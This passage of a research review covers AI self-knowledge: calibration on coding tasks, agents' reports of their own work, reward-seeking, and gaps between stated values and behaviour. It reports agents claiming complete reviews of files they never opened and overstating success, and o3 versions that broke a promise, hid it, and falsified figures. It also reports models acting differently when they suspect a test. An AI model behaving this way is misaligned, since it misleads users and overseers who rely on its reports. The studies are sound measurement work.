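During a long task, a model can see how the work is going, which might help it predict success better than the results of earlier tasks would. In the third experiment, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. After every tool call, the model estimated the chance that it would eventually fix the problem. Barkan and colleagues told the models that they would be judged on their estimates, not their repairs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which proposes training agents to make such estimates, argues that they should predict eventual success because a long task can be done in many valid ways, which often makes it unclear whether a single step was correct.

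Most models' estimates did not become more accurate as the work progressed, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. The Sonnet models at first got better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, which left them worse at telling the two apart than when they started. An agent that has misunderstood a bug can still find files, edit them and see its commands run without errors, which may look like progress.

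Several Sonnet models discriminated significantly better again when they reflected on the finished work. Nearly all the OpenAI models improved step by step. But only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first tool call, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence fell rather than rose as models worked on each of 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Between the first and third quarters of the work, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose true success rate was 27%. The drop was mostly uninformative, because it was about as large on successful runs as on failed ones. For Opus 4.5, it was slightly larger on the tasks the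 model went on to solve.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for an estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of the work to a separate copy of the same model and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. That prompt may have encouraged doubt, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so it is uncertain why their results differ.

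Copies of the models that reviewed the finished repair were highly overconfident. On average, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success when the actual rate was 22%, and GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% when the actual rate was 35%. For all three models, estimates made before starting work were slightly better than these reviews at separating successes from failures, though with only 100 tasks none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimate before starting work was 45%, because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing copy saw a repair that looked sound and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

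### Terminal tasks in late 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models' confidence before they attempted tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a system or managing a service. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model received only the task description. The table shows success rates on single attempts and overconfidence in percentage points.

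| | TBLite: success | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 | 62.3% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 | 31.5% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 | 21.6% | +41 |

GLM-5.2 appears much less overconfident than the small models, mostly because it succeeds more often. Average predictions on TBLite, calculated by adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate, were about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. These predictions were similar even though the models' success rates were very different.

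The models predicted less success on harder tasks. Their success rates were 10 to 24 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on TBLite, but their overconfidence was only 2 or 3 points higher, so their predictions must have fallen almost as far. They recognised the difference in difficulty better than they judged how many tasks they would solve in either set.

Their predictions for individual tasks were less useful. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, and the small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. If each model had predicted its own average success rate for every task, GLM-5.2 would have scored about 0.20 and the small models 0.25 or less. The predictions also did not always reflect differences in the models' abilities. On a task involving a web connection with token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts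 and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, their predictions were roughly right. Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

Other systems outperform GLM-5.2 on these tasks. The leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.1 solve 87.4% of its tasks, so they can overestimate their success rate by at most 12.6 points. To learn whether the strongest models are overconfident, researchers need tasks that those models often fail.

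### Evidence that models underrate themselves

In *LLMs don't know who they are* (5 December 2026), Variengien reported that recent models underestimate their general capability. Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt that would tell them. They knew their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or size. They also estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, gave themselves similar scores, although Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

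Variengien then let the models use the web and write code to test their own capabilities. If they merely lacked information about themselves, this should have helped a great deal, since a model could in principle attempt questions from a published benchmark and compare its results with those of named models. But the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date, which doesn't require observing their own performance. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour, even though they made millions of attempts at very hard tasks during training. Variengien calls these quick experimental results, so the size of the underestimate may change with more careful testing.

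Models can also understate what they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated American economic facts, such as share prices and inflation figures. GPT-5 picked the right answer for 76% of the facts used to measure knowledge, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts in the test. It said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51. It was right on 61% of all the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% for random guessing.

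This is weaker evidence of underconfidence than it looks, because the models had to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value", and someone who is 61% sure of an answer can reasonably choose the second. Picking the right price out of four is also easier than recalling it. Still, GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices and got 59% right. Two small models were overconfident, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting 36–37% right. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, was also the most overconfident model on the terminal tasks.

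FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million ballots would be cast in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and multiplied by the historical ratio of 1.22 to get 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a probability of only 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

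In another case the agent identified how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution, gave this an 8% chance, and was wrong again. These forecasts suggest that the agent gave its own analysis too little weight, but the 8% forecast was still overconfident by the usual measures, because it implied a 92% chance that the resolution would not be adopted. The examples also come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

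### Whether both errors can occur together

A model can overestimate its chances on individual tasks and still underestimate its general capability, because a probability of success is how often the model expects to succeed, while a score on a capability index compares it with other models. Moore and Healy found that people often make both errors on hard tasks.

Mistaking itself for an older model could lead a language model to make both errors. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of tasks and an older one solved 30%. If the new model takes itself for the older one and believes the older one could solve 80%, it will overestimate its own success rate by 20 points while underrating itself against other models. This would fit Variengien's suggestion that models judge themselves by what they have read about earlier systems, provided they also overestimate what those systems could do.

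The existing evidence cannot confirm this explanation, because none of these studies put both questions to the same model. The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, whereas Variengien tested models from late 2026, which may no longer overrate themselves on individual tasks. A direct test would be to ask Claude Fable 5.2 for its score on the capability index and for its chance of success on each of several hundred tasks, hard enough that it fails about half of them. If it underestimated its score but overestimated its chances on the tasks, telling it that it is more capable than it estimated might correct the first error but worsen the second.

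## Do agents report accurately on the work they have done?

Unlike a model predicting its own success, an agent describing finished work can check its log, so few of its errors should come from ignorance. Yet agents often report work they did not do, or success they have not established, in controlled tests and in ordinary use.

### File reviews with unread files

OverclaimBench, the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, has five scenarios. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud configuration files, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns 519 planning documents into a brief for a software team. The prompts ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

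All five tasks can be completed. Smyth and colleagues did not break any tools or withhold any inputs, and the largest collection fills 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their developers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four models with publicly available weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

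In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as touched. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either explicitly claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). In the rest, it admitted the gap. The table gives the percentages among each model's incomplete runs.

| | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
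|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
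| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Explicit false claims are stronger evidence of inaccurate reporting than omissions, which are harder to judge. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it didn't mention that it had not opened 85 of them, and a reader would probably assume that it had. Agents could also report honestly. In another run, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group that it had not read.

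Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files does not explain this, because such lapses should make false claims most common in nearly complete reviews. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more candid about their incomplete reviews.

To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%, and those that admitted it missed 76.8%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But by admitting the gap, these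 agents warned the user that more checking was needed.

The overall rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate how often agents skip files in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The language model that classified the reports gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, though it could have repeated the same mistake each time.

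### Delegation improves coverage, not candour

An agent can read more by splitting the files among several subagents and combining their findings. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models through the same scenarios another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
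| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Of these: claimed a complete review | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of these: silent about the gap | 20.2% | 43.6% |
| Of these: admitted the gap | 19.3% | 6.2% |

The work improved a great deal. Fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs that misled the user fell from 46% to 30.5%. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so. It made explicit false claims somewhat less often but stayed silent about the missing work more than twice as often.

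These results do not establish that delegation makes agents less honest, because the reviews that remained incomplete may have differed from the rest, and for Claude Opus 5 there were only six of them. Delegation also leaves the main agent with less information than a complete log would provide. Subagents usually return a condensed summary, so the main agent may not know which files they skipped, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. This lack of information cannot explain the results without subagents, where the main agent did all the reading itself and 80.7% of incomplete reviews were still misleading.

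### Reports to real developers

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't fully support it. Of the 435 reports they sampled and annotated, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

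That is close to the 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs in which the agent falsely claimed a complete review, but Yang and colleagues use a broader standard, which includes incorrect technical explanations and claims that code works when it has a bug. Their figure could be too low, because they could not settle some claims from the records and did not count these as unfaithful. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their logs and worked in public repositories, so the rate may differ in private companies.

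To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of conversations in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. They classified 339 claims, some under more than one heading:

- Overstated success (69.3%): the agent says that a task is complete or that something works, without having established it.
- Misreported observations (13.3%): the agent misstates a number, an action or the result of a check. One agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of 14.
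- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%): the agent presents a guess about a cause as established, or states an incorrect rule.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%): the agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong thing. One agent reported that the live version of a service was healthy after a fix, but the health check had examined the version before the fix.

In one case of overstated success, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request, a proposal to change a shared project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main copy of the project, and this pull request took its contents from the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent investigated, tried another upload that changed nothing, and then found its mistake. It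 uploaded the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request now contained it.

The agent had really done the merge, the tests and the upload, so a reviewer looking for signs of honest effort would have found plenty. But it inferred from the successful upload that the pull request was up to date, and did not check until the user objected. This failure differs from claiming to have read 239 unopened proofs. It came partly from ignorance, because the agent had not looked at the pull request, but the agent could easily have looked before writing "Done".

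### What the admitted cases leave out

Yang and colleagues included a case only if a user had objected and the agent had then conceded, so their collection cannot show how often agents correct themselves unprompted or keep defending a false claim. It also over-represents errors that users are likely to notice. A user who reruns a program will see that it still crashes, but may never recount a list or question a plausible explanation of the crash. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims. The 37.24% figure avoids this bias because Yang and colleagues sampled those reports whether or not anyone had complained.

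The admitted cases show that agents can sometimes find their own errors when they look again. But a challenge often contains new evidence. A user who writes "It still fails" has carried out an external check and told the agent that something is wrong before it starts looking. The follow-up averaged 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 messages and 5.6 minutes.

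### Can another model catch the false claims?

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the log of the preceding work. FaithDetector extracts each checkable claim and looks for the kinds of error found in the admitted cases. They did not give it anything the user said after the report. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

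On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. With the simple question, those figures were only 59.7% and 78.8%. So a strong model with access to the log can miss two in five unfaithful claims unless it is told what to look for. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", in which more items load as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged this claim, and the simple question missed it.

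These results suggest that the log usually contains enough evidence to expose a false claim. They are somewhat inflated, though, because the evaluation left out claims that the human annotators could not settle from the records. They also don't show that an agent would catch its own errors by running such a check before it reports. Yang and colleagues propose testing this in future work.

### Why agents overclaim

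Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of a finished task. An agent can easily do a short task and report it truthfully. A longer, more tedious task takes more effort to do, but claiming to have done it takes no more effort than before. If the grader sees only the final message, a false claim is the easier way to get a high score, and admitting that the work is unfinished may earn a lower one.

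A small example shows how good the grader has to be. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent has skipped some files. It gets 0.6 points if it admits this, 1 point if it claims a complete review and the grader believes it, and nothing if the grader catches the lie. If the grader catches a fraction *q* of false claims, the expected score for lying is

1 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 1 − *q*

Lying then benefits the agent whenever *q* is below 0.4. The example resembles grading that rewards a guess over "I don't know", except that the agent could read its log instead of guessing.

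Smyth and colleagues' other explanation is that the training tasks may have been easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. "Finish the task" and "report that the task is finished" would then have earned the same rewards, so the agent could have learned either goal without ever being rewarded for a false claim. The difference between the goals would appear only later, on tasks long enough that finishing them takes a lot of effort. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by searching its training logs for false claims with high scores, which should be present under the first explanation and absent under the second.

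Some false claims of checking may have a simpler cause. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change. It also said that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one with no justification. The model may have been reconstructing a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. This could explain a mistaken approval, but it doesn't easily explain claims about files that an agent never opened.

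Smyth and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, but they cite evidence that graders reward appearances. In a study by Wen and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result with an automatic judge. A model trained to predict tool outputs learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores but not its accuracy.

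OpenAI also blamed rewards for apparent success for o3's false claims. After it rewarded GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting that tasks were impossible, that model made far fewer false claims in a similar test. But the three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which OpenAI released later, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. (Training a separate honest report is another approach.)

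### Do models aim to please the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of the reward explanation directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asking whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that follows its developer's wishes behaves the same as one that follows its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

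The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two disagree. They took versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of each learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents, although stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been simpler, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

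Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. In one example, the model from late in training reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept the promise, so it used the tool and did not tell the user. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in regulatory reports.

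The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any invented documents. This would be expected if it was already behaving as though graders reward completion, but the documents may also have influenced it in other ways, such as by drawing attention to honesty in general.

A later version might also absorb the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues concluded that this did not adequately explain the change. In a related experiment that supports their conclusion, they taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, but their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

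This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes is being rewarded, but weaker evidence about why agents overclaim. The models were intermediate versions of o3, not the released product, and they broke promises and falsified figures but did not write reports about unread files. An agent could also learn to write "all files reviewed" out of habit, without any belief about a grader. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, showing the grader only the final message for one copy and also the log for the other, and then run both on OverclaimBench.

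### What developers' own tests report

AI developers now measure false completion claims themselves and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

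An improvement on one test may not carry over to another. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to an earlier Anthropic card, reports a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The rates do not conflict, because they describe different tasks, but someone who saw only the first would trust a long file review far too much.

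Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Its system card has sections on impossible tasks and on honesty, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card also gives a reason for caution about audit scores. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity and found that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

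Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model that is honest because it believes honesty is being graded would do well in an audit but might still overclaim in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by writing neutral prompts that resemble normal requests. If their agents still suspected a test and behaved better because of it, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than the measured rates.

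## Do models describe their own values and conduct accurately?

To test a claim such as "I would not give in to pressure", which can't be settled from a log, researchers can put the model in many situations where it is pressured and compare its predictions with its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this on a large scale and found that a model's description of its own conduct mostly describes AI assistants in general, with a bias in the model's favour.

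### Turning a self-description into a prediction

Seven of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, giving in to a user who disagrees, factual knowledge, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail or similar acts by an agent whose goals are under threat. The other two use a simulated airline desk, where a customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. One measures how often the model breaks the policy, and the other measures how often it passes the customer to a human. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and treated the resulting twelve versions as separate models.

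Each evaluation has many conditions and measures a rate for each. In the sycophancy evaluation, a user disputes the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each condition is an academic subject with 20 questions, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

The main score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted rates *p* and the measured rates *m* across conditions:

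*r* = Σ(*p* − mean *p*)(*m* − mean *m*) / √[Σ(*p* − mean *p*)² × Σ(*m* − mean *m*)²]

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they do not follow them. The correlation ignores the overall level. If a model gives in 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three subjects and predicts 0%, 20% and 40%, its correlation is 1 even though it understates every rate by 20 points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured bias separately, as the average of predicted minus measured rates. When a model predicts the same rate everywhere, the correlation is undefined, and they counted it as zero.

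Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because a rate measured on a few questions is partly luck. The correlation it could expect is called the noise ceiling. For example, if a model gives in about 30% of the time, and its true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, measuring each rate on 20 answers adds random error of about the same size. Roughly half the variation in the measured rates is then noise, and the ceiling is the square root of one half, or about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling for each model on each evaluation and left out the combinations that fell below this value, because a low correlation in those cases could mean that there was no stable pattern to predict.

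### The controls

Llama 3.3 70B shows why the study needed controls. When Blandfort and Pawar asked it how often it would abandon a correct answer, it predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions couldn't identify where it was most likely to give in. They then showed it the exact questions and the user's objections, and asked for a prediction on each. The correlation between its predictions and its actual behavior was then +0.20. This need not reflect self-knowledge, because the average rate at which *other* models gave in, which requires no self-report from Llama, had a correlation of +0.37.

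The most important control is to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives correlations with the target model's behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
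| The model about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the same items (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | +0.53 |

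The controls suggest that the +0.24 models reached after seeing the details reflects a general understanding of how AI assistants behave rather than self-knowledge. A model that can partly work out which situations make almost any assistant more likely to misbehave will do just as well when the question does not mention that model. In that case the result was +0.28, and the difference from +0.24 is within the margin of error.

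Other models' self-descriptions did even better, at +0.35, but some of that advantage probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison scores one model's predictions at a time against every model's behaviour. Predictions made from the exact items correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If models had useful privileged access to themselves, their predictions should fit their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but the difference was only 0.02. Reading their own record of past behaviour also helped models no more than reading another model's.

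The result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average rates / noise ceiling)²

The share is only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. Self-knowledge would have been most useful for airline policy, since other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's own (−0.09). Yet models' self-reports reached only +0.01, or +0.11 when the models were shown the test items. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the evaluation had just seven held-out conditions. The items also showed only the opening of a long conversation, and the models may have failed to foresee how it would develop.

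The predictions may contain a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items still correlated with a model's own behaviour at +0.12. But those predictions could also reflect something general about the items that the other models' average didn't capture.

### A shift in the model's favour

On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they could see the test items. They predicted higher rates for themselves on factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, so a general preference for low numbers does not explain the difference. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparisons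 they had planned.

A more flattering answer is not always less accurate. Working from a description, models understated their use of forbidden tools by 42 percentage points. But when they predicted how often they would choose a wrong answer for extra points, their predictions were only 2 percentage points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high.

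Models might also have accurate information about their behaviour but not report it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique designed for embarrassing questions. The model reports only *how many* of the behaviours on a list it would engage in. Comparing its answers for lists with and without a harmful behaviour gives a rate for that behaviour without a direct admission. For the six smaller models, these rates had no correlation with actual behaviour (0.00), so the technique uncovered no hidden knowledge.

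Yet the models' answers depended on how bad the behaviour sounded. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the question spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%, even though more detail about the test should have helped it predict.

### Larger models

On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three largest models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) than for the smaller ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The interval is wide enough that size could still make a real difference. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports, but with so few entries, chance could easily produce a trend of that size.

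Reasoning helped two of the three models predict their own behaviour from the exact items, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general. The large models' predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. If later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 predict their own behaviour better, researchers will need the same controls to tell whether the models know themselves better or just know more about AI.

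### Stated values and actual choices

Other researchers ask models what they value, rather than how often they would do something. They compare these stated preferences with revealed preferences, which they infer from the models' choices in particular situations. The difference between the two is called the stated-revealed gap.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then posed specific cases. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. They then gave the sentence "The nurse walked into the room" and asked whether the next speaker was "she" or "he". They measured the gap as

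*D* = |share of specific choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. But many of these gaps are not errors in how the models describe themselves. One general question asked whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the specific cases told the model to play Peter or Kate and choose whom to date. A model can answer the two differently without contradicting anything it has said about itself. The stereotype test also offered no neutral pronoun, so a model could avoid the stereotype only by assuming the nurse was a man.

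Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared how models rank values when asked with how they rank them in their choices. They drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the stated ranking, they asked models to choose between pairs of values. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each option served different values, and counted which values the models' choices favored. In one dilemma, reporting that another AI has falsified its results would halt medical trials that are helping dying patients. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative about the models' choices rather than the reverse of them. Both models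 ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices.

Part of this gap comes from how researchers ask the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models but sometimes let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When they allowed this only for the stated values, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. In a forced choice, a model with no real preference between learning and adaptability must still pick one, and such arbitrary picks distort the ranking. Leaving them out keeps the preferences the model holds more firmly.

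When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models chose a neutral answer almost every time, which left few decisions to build a ranking from. Forced dilemmas are still a reasonable test, since an agent at work often has to do one thing or another. But a single correlation cannot show how well a model knows its values, because the same model can score 0.2 or 0.7 depending on the options it gets.

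Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of its values in its system prompt, but this did not reliably bring its choices in dilemmas closer to the ranking. In the Claude models, it made the match worse. The reminder should have helped if the models had merely forgotten their values, though it may have been too long to be useful. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

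### The reasons models give for a choice

A model can also misdescribe the reason for a choice it has just made. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. The options differed on four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. From earlier choices, they estimated a weight β for each attribute and used the weights to predict new ones:

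log-odds of choosing A = constant + Σ β × (A's level − B's level)

Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.5 for durability and 0.9 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety, so the contributions are +1.2, +1.0 and −0.9. With a constant of zero, the model should choose A about 79% of the time, and efficacy counts as the main driver.

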